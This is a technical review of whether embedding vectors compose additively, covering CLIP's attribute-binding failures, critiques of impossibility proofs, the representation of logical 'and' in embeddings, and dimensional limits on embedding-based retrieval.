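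For a small Sentence-BERT model, the predicted vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the real one, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. The real vector was among the five nearest to the prediction in 59% of cases, compared with 4% for shuffled labels. An embedding model from OpenAI did almost exactly as well. Averaged token vectors from Llama 2, a large language model from Meta, gave a cosine of 0.94, but this isn't a better result because shuffled labels already gave 0.82. An untrained BERT model gave 0.99 with either real or shuffled labels because all its sentence vectors point in nearly the same direction.

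The same caution applies to the paper's finding about layers. In Sentence-BERT, the cosine drops from 0.94 to 0.78 at the last layer, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a loss of additivity. But the shuffled-label baseline drops further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between the two grows from 0.11 to 0.29.

The experiment is good evidence that sums predict sentence embeddings far better than chance, though not perfectly. It is not evidence about word order, because the concept labels have no order and averaging the sentences in each group removes much of the difference in their wording.

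### Overlap, difference and union

In *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked whether sentence vectors behave like sets of information. Suppose sentence A says that Emma enjoyed a walk in the park and took photographs, and sentence B says that Emma walked in the park and admired the flowers. Their overlap is that Emma walked in the park. Their difference is what is in A but not in B, such as the photographs, and their union is everything in either sentence.

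The researchers made about 192,000 such examples from news articles. For each one, they took three consecutive sentences and had GPT-3.5 merge the first with the second and the second with the third. The middle sentence is the overlap of the two merged sentences, and each merged sentence is the union of its sources. They tested sixteen encoders against six criteria. Three of the criteria use a projection, which is the point in the plane through A and B that is nearest to a given vector.

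| Criterion | What the vectors should do | Result across encoders |
|---|---|---|
| C1, overlap | The overlap is more similar to A and to B than they are to each other | 24% to 29% of examples |
| C2, overlap | Its projection lies between A and B | Nearly all (99.8% for GPT-3 embeddings) |
| C3, difference | B is less similar to the difference than A is, and less similar to it than to A | 12% to 35% |
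| C4, difference | The vector A − B is more similar to the difference than to B | 43% to 76% |
| C5, difference | Its projection lies close to A | Nearly all |
| C6, union | Its projection lies between A and B, or near the longer vector if their lengths differ | Between A and B |

The percentages for C1, C3 and C4 are averages over a range of required margins, so they depend on the margins chosen. The comparison between encoders is more informative. The same small Sentence-BERT model came first on all three, ahead of every large language model tested. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because Sentence-BERT was trained to produce useful embeddings, while most of the language models were trained to predict the next word. The result therefore doesn't carry over to current embedders, which start from a language model and then add contrastive training.

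The criteria with near-perfect results are weak tests. The overlap and the union of two sentences both project to a place between them, although the overlap contains only what the sentences share and the union contains everything in both. The projection also ignores whatever part of a vector lies outside the plane. C4 is easy to pass because, for vectors of length one, (A − B) · B equals A · B − 1, which is never above zero. For example, it is −0.4 when A and B have a cosine of 0.6. A sentence equally similar to A and B has a dot product of 0 with A − B, so it passes C4 at a margin of zero even though it doesn't describe what distinguishes A from B.

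C3 may also favour some encoders. To make sure that neighbouring sentences had little in common, the researchers kept only pairs whose cosine similarity was below 0.25 according to various encoders. In four of the six kinds of difference example, such a pair serves as B and the difference, the same two that C3 requires to be dissimilar. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how well their criteria distinguish between models. The study offers little support for additive composition beyond showing that combined sentences tend to lie between their sources.

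### What shuffling does to a vector

If embeddings were strictly bags of words, shuffling a text would leave its vector unchanged. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares the averaged vectors of texts before and after shuffling them in blocks of eight, four, two and one words. For T5, a transformer from Google, the cosine similarity fell from 0.91 with blocks of eight to 0.73 with single words. For BERT, it fell from 0.89 to 0.72. For T5's vectors from before the network adds context, it stayed near 0.90 at every block size. Averaged vectors from GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two other transformers, changed less than those from T5 and BERT, so how closely an embedding resembles a bag of words also depends on the model and on how it forms its single vector.

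Newer embeddings taken from large language models reflect word order. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compares several older and newer models on jumbled sentences and ranks Llama 2 as the best at capturing word order. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), which also uses Llama 2, reordering the input changed the embeddings much more than rewording the prompt did. The paper measures this with CKA, which equals 1 when two sets of embeddings have the same pattern of similarities among texts. CKA was above 0.90 between different prompts, but 0.67 to 0.71 for two ways of reordering the text, one of them full reversal.

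*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds something similar when it compares two language models. When both received the same 750 sentences, the correlation between their patterns of similarity was 0.47. It was 0.44 when one model received paraphrases and 0.22 when it received the same words scrambled, about as low as for bare word lists. In the first layer, scrambling one model's sentences lowered the correlation only slightly, and less than paraphrasing them did. Sensitivity to word order appeared only in deeper layers, where transformers combine information from different words.

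These experiments refute the claim that word order barely changes the vector, at least for these models. They are weaker evidence that the vector encodes what the order means, because a scrambled sentence is usually nonsense, and a model might place all nonsense in an unusual region without encoding who did what to whom. A stricter test swaps two words so that the sentence still makes sense but means something different.

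### Swapped captions

Image-text models allow such a test, because the image shows which caption is right. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. A model receives an image, its correct caption and an altered caption made of the same words. The caption with the higher cosine similarity to the image counts as the model's answer. The attribution task swaps the adjectives, so "an orange square and a blue triangle" becomes "a blue square and an orange triangle". The relation task swaps the two things, so "a horse eating grass" becomes "grass eating a horse". The order tasks shuffle the caption more thoroughly.

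*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time on both attribution and relation, where guessing scores 50%. Contrastive training may explain these low scores. In training, CLIP has to pick each image's caption out of tens of thousands, and the wrong captions almost never contain the same words in another order, so it can pick the right one just by knowing which things are present. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore fine-tuned CLIP with hard negatives, which are captions whose nouns and adjectives have been shuffled. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attribution and 81% on relation.

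However, many of the altered captions, such as one about grass eating a horse, were easy to recognise without looking at the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the better rating beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from ARO and similar benchmarks.

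Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement benchmark. They used ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, and people removed any that fit the image. They then balanced the set so that plausibility and grammar no longer revealed the correct caption. On the resulting 7,512 examples, the accuracy of the two text-only models fell to 50%.

CLIP's weakness remained after the bias was removed. When the wrong caption replaced one object with another, the best of the 17 models was right 97% of the time. When it swapped two objects, the best score was 67%, and when it swapped two attributes, 75%. People scored 99% to 100% on all of these. The figure for swapped objects rests on only 246 examples, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The models do well when the wrong caption contains a new word and poorly when it only rearranges the same words, as one would expect of a bag of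 words.

Training on hard negatives helped much less on SugarCrepe. On swapped captions made in the old way, CLIP scored 69% after ordinary fine-tuning and 94% after fine-tuning with swapped negatives. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the same two models scored 71% and 76%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models trained on hard negatives had mostly learned to spot odd captions.

### The argument that an ideal CLIP must confuse bindings

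Matching each attribute to the right object is called attribute binding. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that CLIP's trouble with it comes from geometry, so that no training could remove it. They imagine perfect encoders that can place each image and text anywhere among the vectors of length one, and they set four conditions for the result:

1. Concepts. An image of a car is more similar to the text "car" than to "ball", and an image of both is more similar to each of those texts than to "cat". Images of the same object with different attributes are more similar than images of different objects.
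2. Attribute binding. An image of a red car is more similar to "red" than an image of a black car is. An image of a red car and a black ball does not have the same vector as one of a black car and a red ball.
3. Spatial relationships. Images that differ in where things are do not have the same vector, and images that share a location or relationship are more similar than images that don't.
4. Negation. "Not a car" is less similar to images of cars than other texts are, with some further requirements.

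The paper's abstract states that no space can satisfy any two of these conditions, but the proofs are meant to show only that condition 1 conflicts with each of the others.

The first step is a lemma about superposition, according to which an image of two objects must lie exactly along the sum of the two single-object vectors. Call these vectors i₁ and i₂, out of M concepts in all. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector v that is as similar as possible to i₁ and i₂ and as dissimilar as possible to the rest. This amounts to maximising

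v · (2i₁ + 2i₂ − S)

where S is the sum of all M concept vectors. They take S to be about zero, since random vectors in many dimensions are spread evenly in all directions. The best v then points along i₁ + i₂.

However, Condition 1 only requires some similarities to be greater than others, not this maximum, so many vectors satisfy it. If the embeddings of "car", "ball" and "cat" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), an image of a car and a ball could be at (0.8, 0.6, 0) or (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both vectors are more similar to "car" and "ball" than to "cat".

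The assumption about S is also wrong for random vectors. Their average is close to zero, but their sum is not. A hundred unit vectors at right angles add up to a vector of length 10, while 2i₁ + 2i₂ has a length of only about 2.8. The best v in that case has a cosine of 0.14 with i₁ + i₂, so the two are nearly at right angles. S is exactly zero only for special arrangements such as a regular simplex, in which the vectors are equally far apart and cancel out. Kang and colleagues use a simplex in their proof about negation, and this part of the derivation works for that arrangement.

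Embeddings from trained encoders do not look like a simplex. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) reports that captions encoded by Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, have an average cosine of 0.84 to 0.88 with one another across three datasets. Vectors that sum to zero would have a slightly negative average cosine. The comparison is indirect because these are detailed captions rather than single concepts.

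Superposition might still roughly describe real images, even though the proof doesn't establish it. Kang and colleagues found that the similarity between photographs and the labels of the objects in them fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, it was no higher than for images of random noise. A sum of k vectors at right angles has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, which falls from 0.71 for two objects to 0.38 for seven. This fits the trend, but similarity could also fall because objects in crowded photographs are smaller and harder to recognise.

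### The binding lemma

The second lemma adds attributes. Because a red car must stay similar to other cars, its vector can be only a small shift away from that of a typical car. Kang and colleagues assume that this shift points along the text vector of the attribute:

i(red car) = (1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red)

Here δ is a small number, and p is chosen so that the length stays at one. For objects that are equally related to red, the same p t(red) turns "ball" into "red ball". By the superposition lemma, the vector for a red car and a black ball then lies along

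(1 − δ)(i(car) + i(ball)) + p t(red) + q t(black)

and so does the vector for a black car and a red ball. The two images have the same embedding, which violates condition 2.

Everything depends on the shift being the same for every object. Kang and colleagues themselves call this a strong assumption, and condition 2 doesn't require it. It requires the shift to have some component along "red" and leaves the rest open. A small example shows what that freedom allows. Let the first four coordinates stand for car, ball, red and black, and let a fifth depend on the pairing:

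- red car: (1, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.1)
- black car: (1, 0, 0, 0.3, −0.1)
- red ball: (0, 1, 0.3, 0, −0.1)
- black ball: (0, 1, 0, 0.3, 0.1)

Without the fifth coordinate, both scenes add up to (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3), as the lemma predicts. With it, "red car, black ball" is (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and "black car, red ball" is (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, −0.2), and their cosine is 0.96. If each caption has the same vector as its image, the right caption scores 1 and the swapped one 0.96, so cosine similarity picks correctly. The other requirements hold as well. The red car has a cosine of 0.90 with the black car and 0.07 with the red ball, and it is more similar to "red" than the black car is. All four vectors have the same length, so scaling them to length one changes nothing. The superposition lemma still holds in this example, and only the shared shift fails.

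Kang and colleagues tried to guard against this by adding random noise to the shift, and the two scenes still had a cosine of about 1 in their simulation. But condition 2 only rules out a cosine of exactly 1, and a small difference is enough to rank the captions correctly if it appears reliably in both the image and its caption. The argument may still explain why binding is fragile. If objects have to dominate the vectors, the pairing can contribute only a small part of the score, and ordinary encoder errors can hide it.

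The proof about spatial relationships has a similar gap. The stated condition only requires images with different locations or relationships to have different vectors. The proof relies on a stronger condition, that one image's spatial component has a positive dot product with those of two others, which the construction has made exact opposites. No vector can meet the stronger condition, but the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with one coordinate for location and one for relationship, meet the stated one because they are all different.

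### Bindings that the score loses

If the binding lemma held for the real CLIP, the two scenes would have identical vectors, and nothing could recover the pairing from them. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this on the image encoder and the text encoder separately. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. For each kind of object, they trained a linear classifier to predict its colour from the vector of the whole scene, then tested it on combinations of colour and object left out of training.

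On scenes of simple shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text. The paper's baseline of 12%, for guessing among eight colours, is too low, because someone who knew only which two colours were present could guess right half the time. A better baseline comes from encoders that the researchers trained to detect the attributes without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's scores are well above both, so its vectors do contain information about which colour belongs to which object.

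A second experiment removes the problem of guessing by testing whether an image with many green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. Red objects and spheres are present either way, so the answer depends on whether any single object is both. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the image. Comparing the image with captions did no better than chance.

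The cosine between image and caption doesn't capture which colour goes with which object in the two-object scenes too. Given the correct caption and one with the colours exchanged, CLIP picked the right one 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the dataset. The two encoders seem to record the pairing in different directions, since the classifier weights learned for images and for text had a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.20.

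A difference in direction should be fixable without changing the encoders. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix that multiplies each text vector before the comparison, using captions with swapped attributes as hard negatives. Accuracy on unseen examples rose to between 94% and 97%. Retraining the whole model with the same kind of negatives raised it to 100%. For these scenes, then, re-projecting the vectors nearly fixes the problem and retraining CLIP does fix it, although Kang and colleagues had concluded that neither could. Each image and each text still has only one vector, so a single vector can store which of two objects has which colour.

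It is less clear how far this extends. The classifiers' accuracy on images fell from about 90% to about 60% as the number of objects grew, while their accuracy on text stayed above 80%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, which describe ordinary photographs, the matrix raised CLIP's score from 62% to 74%, about the same as NegCLIP's 75%. Some of that gain probably comes from training on similar material, since the matrix was trained on COCO, the set of captioned photographs from which SugarCrepe was made. Hsieh and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on COCO without any swapped captions gave 71%. A matrix trained on captions from a different source reached 68%.

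## Conjunction: why averaging two vectors is not the same as "and"

A photograph satisfies "red and a car" only if it satisfies both parts, and no amount of redness makes up for the absence of a car. A simple way to search for the combination is to add the vectors for "red" and "car" and look for documents near the result. The score of a document d is then

(red + car) · d = red · d + car · d

so the query measures total similarity. Averaging the two vectors, or scaling their sum to length one, multiplies every document's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose two photographs have these similarities:

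| Photograph | "red" | "car" | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red sunset | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A reddish-brown van | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The sum gives the van and the sunset the same score. The minimum, which is the score of the weaker part, puts the van well ahead. If the sunset scored 0.2 for "car", the sum would rank it first.

A better query vector cannot always fix this. If we add a photograph of a white car with similarities of 0.1 and 0.9, and each photograph's vector contains only its two similarities, then the van at (0.5, 0.5) is exactly halfway between the sunset at (0.9, 0.1) and the white car at (0.1, 0.9). The van's dot product with any query is the average of theirs, so no query ranks it above both. Real vectors have more coordinates, which may make such a query possible.

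### Why "mother" is not "parent" times "female"

Schockaert (2021), in *Modelling Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Attribute Dependencies with Embeddings*, examined conjunction in embeddings where a dot product determines the probability that a thing has an attribute. For a thing e and an attribute a, that probability is σ(a · e). The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A mother is a parent who is female, so one might require

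σ(mother · e) = σ(parent · e) × σ(female · e)

for every possible e. At the zero vector all three dot products are 0, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the equation says that 0.5 equals 0.25.

The equation also fails away from the zero vector, where real items are more likely to lie. In three or more dimensions, there is a unit vector e at right angles to both "parent" and "female". The right-hand side is again 0.25, so mother · e must be about −1.10. But −e is also at right angles to both, so mother · (−e) must be about −1.10 too. Both can't be true, because mother · (−e) is +1.10 if mother · e is −1.10.

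Replacing the product with the minimum doesn't help. Because σ always rises with its input, the requirement becomes mother · e = min(parent · e, female · e) for every e. Substituting −e for e gives mother · e = max(parent · e, female · e). The minimum and maximum are equal for every e only if "parent" and "female" are the same vector.

### Rules that averages cannot fit

Schockaert then sets a less demanding test. It averages the vectors of a thing's known attributes and predicts a further attribute if the dot product of that average with the further attribute's vector reaches a threshold. For example, the embedding captures "parent and female imply mother" if the average of "parent" and "female" reaches the threshold for "mother".

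In a two-dimensional example, "parent" is (−1, 1), "female" is (1, 1) and "mother" is (0, 1), and a vector counts as a mother if its dot product with "mother" is at least 0. The average of "parent" and "female" is (0, 1), which scores 1, so a female parent correctly counts as a mother. But "parent" and "female" each score 1 alone, so every parent and every female also counts as a mother. Different vectors would not fix this, because the score of an average is the average of the scores. If the average reaches the threshold, at least one of the two attributes reaches it alone.

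A plain sum escapes this argument, since two scores of 0.6 add up to more than a threshold of 1. Schockaert's first counterexample rules out sums as well. It asks for an embedding in which a and b imply x, c and d imply x, and nothing else follows. For instance, let a, b, c and d be the vectors for "25", "December", "July" and "4", and let x stand for "public holiday in the United States". Christmas and Independence Day should pass the threshold λ, while 25 July and 4 December should not:

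1. (a + b)/2 · x ≥ λ
2. (c + d)/2 · x ≥ λ
3. (a + c)/2 · x < λ
4. (b + d)/2 · x < λ

Adding the first two lines and doubling gives (a + b + c + d) · x ≥ 4λ. Doing the same with the last two gives (a + b + c + d) · x < 4λ, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so adding more doesn't help. Using sums instead of averages leads to the same contradiction, with 2λ in place of 4λ. Kang and colleagues' binding lemma relies on similar arithmetic, since the parts of two different pairings also add up to the same total.

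The proof assumes that "25" has the same vector in every date. This is true of averaged word vectors and of finished embeddings that are added together, but not of the context-dependent token vectors that an encoder such as EmbeddingGemma 2 averages. The counterexample therefore doesn't establish a limit on what such an encoder can do with the full text of a query.

### Distance thresholds and vectors of length one

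Replacing the dot product with a distance solves the holiday problem. Put "25" at (−1, 0), "December" at (1, 0), "July" at (0, −1), "4" at (0, 1) and "holiday" at (0, 0). Then 25 December and 4 July both average to (0, 0), the same point as "holiday", while 25 July and 4 December average to points 0.71 away from it.

However, Schockaert shows that distances fail once 25 July and 4 December also need a label, such as "working day". Each date's vector is the midpoint of its day and month vectors, so the two holidays and the two working days have the same centre, the average of all four day and month vectors. For any label, the squared distances to two points add up to twice the squared distance to their centre plus half the squared distance between the points. Because the two pairs share a centre, the pair whose dates are closer together has the smaller total, wherever the label is. "Holiday"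 must be nearer to the holidays than to the working days, which requires the holidays to be the closer pair, but "working day" requires the opposite.

The version nearest to current practice scales the sum to length one. Its counterexample gives label x to the pairs ab and cd, and label y to the other four pairs. If suitable vectors existed, a flat boundary through the origin would separate the x pairs from the y pairs. Since the sum of a and b would lie on the x side, at least one of a and b would too, and the same holds for c and d. Adding those two vectors gives another vector on the x side, but their pair should have label y. The result is the same for distance and dot-product thresholds, which are equivalent for vectors of length one. Schockaert extends the argument to weighted averages with non-negative weights.

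### Three constructions that work

The same paper gives three ways to represent any set of such rules exactly. All of them use one coordinate for each possible world that fits the background knowledge, as in the toy world of photographs. If a mother is by definition a female parent, there are four worlds, because a person may be neither a parent nor female, only a parent, only female, or both and therefore a mother. The first way sets an attribute's coordinates to 1 in the worlds where it is true and to a large negative number, here −10, in the worlds where it is false. It also adds a fifth coordinate that is always 1.

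| | Neither | Parent only | Female only | All three | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | −10 | 1 | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Female | −10 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mother | −10 | −10 | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of "parent" and "female" | −10 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The average after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ReLU, a standard neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with 0. Applying it to the average of "parent" and "female" leaves only the constant and the entry for the world in which both attributes are true. The dot product with "mother" is then 1 + 1 = 2, which passes a threshold of 0. "Parent" alone becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) and scores −10 + 1 + 1 = −8, so it no longer implies "mother". Without the ReLU, "parent", "female" and their average would all score 192.

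The second construction multiplies vectors of 1s and 0s coordinate by coordinate, as in the toy-world example "a dog and brown". Each attribute also needs a second vector for scoring, with −10 in place of 0, because the score would be symmetric if each attribute had only one vector.

The third construction uses a 1 to mark each world that an attribute rules out. "Parent" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "female" is (1, 1, 0, 0). Their coordinate-wise maximum, (1, 1, 1, 0), rules out every world that "mother" rules out, so "mother" follows. Order embeddings use this comparison. In all three constructions, one false attribute eliminates a world however many others are true there, whereas in a plain average the true attributes can compensate for the false one.

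The maximum cannot represent exceptions, because adding an attribute never removes a conclusion. In Schockaert's example, a document containing "apple" is probably about food, but one containing both "apple" and "safari" is probably about technology. The ReLU and product constructions can represent such exceptions.

The drawback is the number of coordinates, since twenty unrelated attributes allow 2²⁰ possible worlds, more than a million. *Embeddings as Epistemic States* (Schockaert, 2022) shows that standard ways of combining vectors, such as sums, averages and maxima, cannot avoid this if the result must contain exactly the combined knowledge. They need at least one dimension per property, and if the vectors are to represent arbitrary logical formulas, the properties are the possible worlds. An arbitrary function could avoid this limit by encoding everything in the digits of one number.

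The 2022 paper also explains why sums do badly even with enough dimensions. In its example, a committee is complete if its members together cover five topics. Suppose the first researcher knows topics 1 and 2, the second knows 1 to 4, and the third knows 4 and 5. The second and third researchers form a complete committee, and their topic vectors add up to (1, 1, 1, 2, 1), which totals 6. The first and second don't cover topic 5, but their vectors add up to (2, 2, 1, 1, 0), which also totals 6. The coordinate-wise maximum counts each covered topic once, so it gives totals of 5 and 4. Schockaert shows that no other encoding lets sums or averages solve this problem with a linear score.

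### When addition does approximate "and"

Despite these results, adding "royal" and "woman" does give something close to "queen" in some word embeddings. The explanation in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* was that adding vectors multiplies the probabilities they assign to neighbouring words. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, set out a proof by Allen and Hospedales that states when this is exact. It starts from embeddings in which a dot product equals a logarithm:

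v(w) · u(c) = log [ p(w | c) / p(w) ]

Here v(w) is the vector of word w, u(c) is the vector of a neighbouring word c, and the ratio compares how often w occurs near c with how often it occurs overall. Suppose "royal" is 20 times as common as usual near "throne", and "woman" is 5 times as common. If the two words occur independently, both near "throne" and overall, their combination is 20 × 5 = 100 times as common as usual near "throne". Taking natural logarithms turns this product into a sum, 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6. If this is true for every neighbouring word, the vector of the combination has the same dot product with each u(c) as v(royal) + v(woman) does, and the two vectors are equal.

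Adding therefore works for logarithms of probabilities but not for the probabilities themselves. If the sunset's 0.9 and 0.1 were independent probabilities, their product would be 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the van. The natural logarithms add up to −2.4 for the sunset and −1.4 for the van, so the van ranks first.

Independence is a strong assumption. Every queen is a woman, so "queen and woman" should mean the same as "queen", but addition counts "woman" twice. The starting equation is also inexact for real embeddings, because training leaves extra terms in the dot products. Naito and colleagues reduced the error by subtracting the average word vector, weighted by how often each word occurs. They report that addition then placed the right word among the top 100 3.5 times as often. The gain was small on a 2012 test of sentence similarity, where each sentence was the sum of its word vectors.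 Correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.55 for one type of word vector and from 0.32 to 0.37 for another.

The same account also covers "or". For "box or instance", two senses of "case", the probabilities add instead of multiplying. When the logarithms are small, the resulting vector is roughly the average of the two, weighted by frequency. So for equally common words, "and" is the sum of the two vectors and "or" is roughly their average. The sum and the average differ only in length, which cosine similarity ignores. Under this account, a search that builds both queries by addition and scales them to length one cannot distinguish "red and car" from "red or car".

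*The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) explains that adding two word vectors reinforces the features they share and cancels out the rest. *Learning Semantically and Additively Compositional Distributional Representations* (2016) uses addition to approximate an intersection for this reason. With only two vectors, though, the unshared features cancel only partly. The average of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) is (1, 0.5, 0.5), while their intersection is (1, 0, 0).

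### Learning an intersection

If fixed arithmetic doesn't give "and", a model might learn an operation that does. Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs*, tried this on networks of facts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their system answers a request for drugs that treat both of two diseases in three steps:

1. It multiplies each disease's vector by a learned matrix for "is treated by", which gives one query vector per disease.
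2. It passes each query vector through a small neural network, takes the coordinate-wise mean or minimum of the outputs, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.
3. It returns the drugs whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the result.

"Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs" proves that this design can answer every such query about the known facts exactly, but the proof uses one dimension per item in the network and combines vectors by taking the minimum in each dimension. The model tested in the paper had 128 dimensions for about 97,000 drugs, diseases, proteins and other items.

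Part of the training used hard negatives that satisfy one half of the query, such as drugs that treat the first disease but not the second. The same kind of wrong answer made the hardest test. On simple queries, the researchers compared the learned operation with a baseline that predicts each link separately and multiplies the probabilities. These are the AUC scores, with guessing at 50%:

| Test | Multiplied probabilities | Learned intersection |
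|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, random wrong answers | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Biomedical, half-right answers | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Reddit, random wrong answers | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| Reddit, half-right answers | 64.3% | 64.5% |

Wrong answers that satisfy only part of the query test "and" better than random ones, which rarely satisfy either part. On the partly correct answers, the learned operation was barely better than multiplication, and both were far from reliable. The learned operation's main advantage is speed on longer queries with unnamed intermediate items, where the baseline would have to try every possible item. Training on compound queries raised AUC by an average of 13% to 14% over versions that were trained only on single links and used a plain mean or minimum as the intersection. The system could not handle "or" or "not".

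Successors such as Query2Box and ConE represent a query as a region instead of a point. Others keep vectors but combine them differently. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses the coordinate-wise minimum or product, so that a possibility excluded by any one input stays excluded.

### Conjunction in text and image search

A search engine can also leave the combining to its encoder by embedding the whole request as one text. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, compared this with adding the vectors of the parts. Their text queries came from QUEST, a benchmark of requests with several conditions whose answers are Wikipedia pages. Their image queries asked for photographs containing particular objects. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100:

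| Query | Full text | Added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, A and B | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia, A and B and C | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Photographs, A and B | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| Photographs, A and B and C | 10.7 | 2.2 |

Both methods do poorly, but addition is clearly worse. Taking the minimum of the separate scores doesn't solve the problem either. On QUEST, minimum and maximum rules averaged 5.6 across six types of query, including "or" and "not", while the full query text scored 6.5 with the same text encoder. One possible reason is that cosines for different concepts aren't on a common scale, so 0.5 may be a high score for "red" and a low one for "car", but rescaling the scores within each set of candidates left the result at 5.6. The full text also seems to carry information that the separate parts lack.

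Vexler and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of score. For "A and B" they usually rank documents by

2 × (score for the full text) − (the higher of the scores for A and B)

If the full-text score is the average of the two part scores, this formula gives the lower of the two. With a full-text score of 0.5 for both photographs, the sunset gets 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the van gets 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On QUEST's two-part conjunctions, the formula raised the retrieval score from 3.8 to 5.3 for one encoder and by 16% for two others. It added only 3% for an encoder already trained on logical queries, and it lowered the score by 7% for SigLIP, an image-text model.

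The method compares each of 1,000 candidates with several query vectors. The researchers also tried searching for a single query vector that maximised the same formula. With that vector, the score on two-part queries rose only from 3.8 to 4.0, and the score on three-part queries fell from 4.2 to 3.9. So most of the improvement on "and" depended on keeping the scores for each query vector separate until the end.

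Adding vectors with one coordinate per vocabulary word has a similar problem. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that builds queries by adding and subtracting such vectors. On QUEST's two-part and three-part conjunctions, it scored 0.06 and 0.02 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. LogiCoL, a point-embedding model trained on queries of this kind, scored 0.12 and 0.13.

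A sum can still work well as "and" when each term is close to either zero or its full value. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, adds up a weight for each query word that a document contains. If two words have similar weights, a document with both beats a document with only one. Degenhart and colleagues compared BM25 with point-embedding models on LIMIT+, a collection of 50,000 invented people, each with a list of things they like. Most of the queries are compound, asking, for example, who likes one thing and also another. BM25 found 84% of the right people within its first 100 results, while the best point-embedding model found 13%. But "and" can't be the main reason for that gap, because no point-embedding model found more than 15% even when the query named only one thing.

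## How many combinations of documents a vector space can return

Queries that use "and", "or" and "not" can ask for almost any set of documents. If every page in a collection of a million has a unique description, "A or B" can pick out any of about 500 billion pairs. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, make a similar point about the QUEST dataset, whose queries include "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". With 325,000 pages and 20 answers per query, there are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible answer sets, and QUEST's 3,357 queries cover almost none of them.

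A search engine that ranks documents by dot product can return a set only if some query vector scores every document in the set above all the others. If three documents have the one-dimensional embeddings 1, 2 and 3, a positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3, so the top two can be {2, 3} or {1, 2} but never {1, 3}. No query encoder can return {1, 3} from these embeddings, because the query vector it would need doesn't exist. Averaging two vectors to represent "and" is a separate problem, because a suitable query vector may exist even though the average misses it.

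### Any k documents in 2k + 1 dimensions

A retriever ranks documents correctly for a query if every relevant document scores higher than every irrelevant one, by any margin. Relevance can be recorded in a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which query and document vectors can have dot products with these signs. Weller and colleagues show that the minimum number of dimensions needed to rank the relevant documents first for every query is either the sign-rank or one less.

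If the table has a row for every set of k documents, its sign-rank is 2k + 1, no matter how many documents there are (provided there are more than 3k). Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, retell the 1985 proof by Alon, Frankl and Rödl that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. It gives each document a number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). A query vector is then a list of coefficients, and its dot product with a document is the value of a polynomial at t. For k = 2, let the documents have t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let 2 and 5 be the relevant ones. The polynomial

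−(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 4.5)(t − 5.5)

is positive at 2 and 5 and negative at every other whole number. Multiplied out, it has five coefficients, so five dimensions are enough. In general, the polynomial has to change sign at most twice for each relevant document, which a polynomial of degree 2k can do. Another billion irrelevant documents would make no difference.

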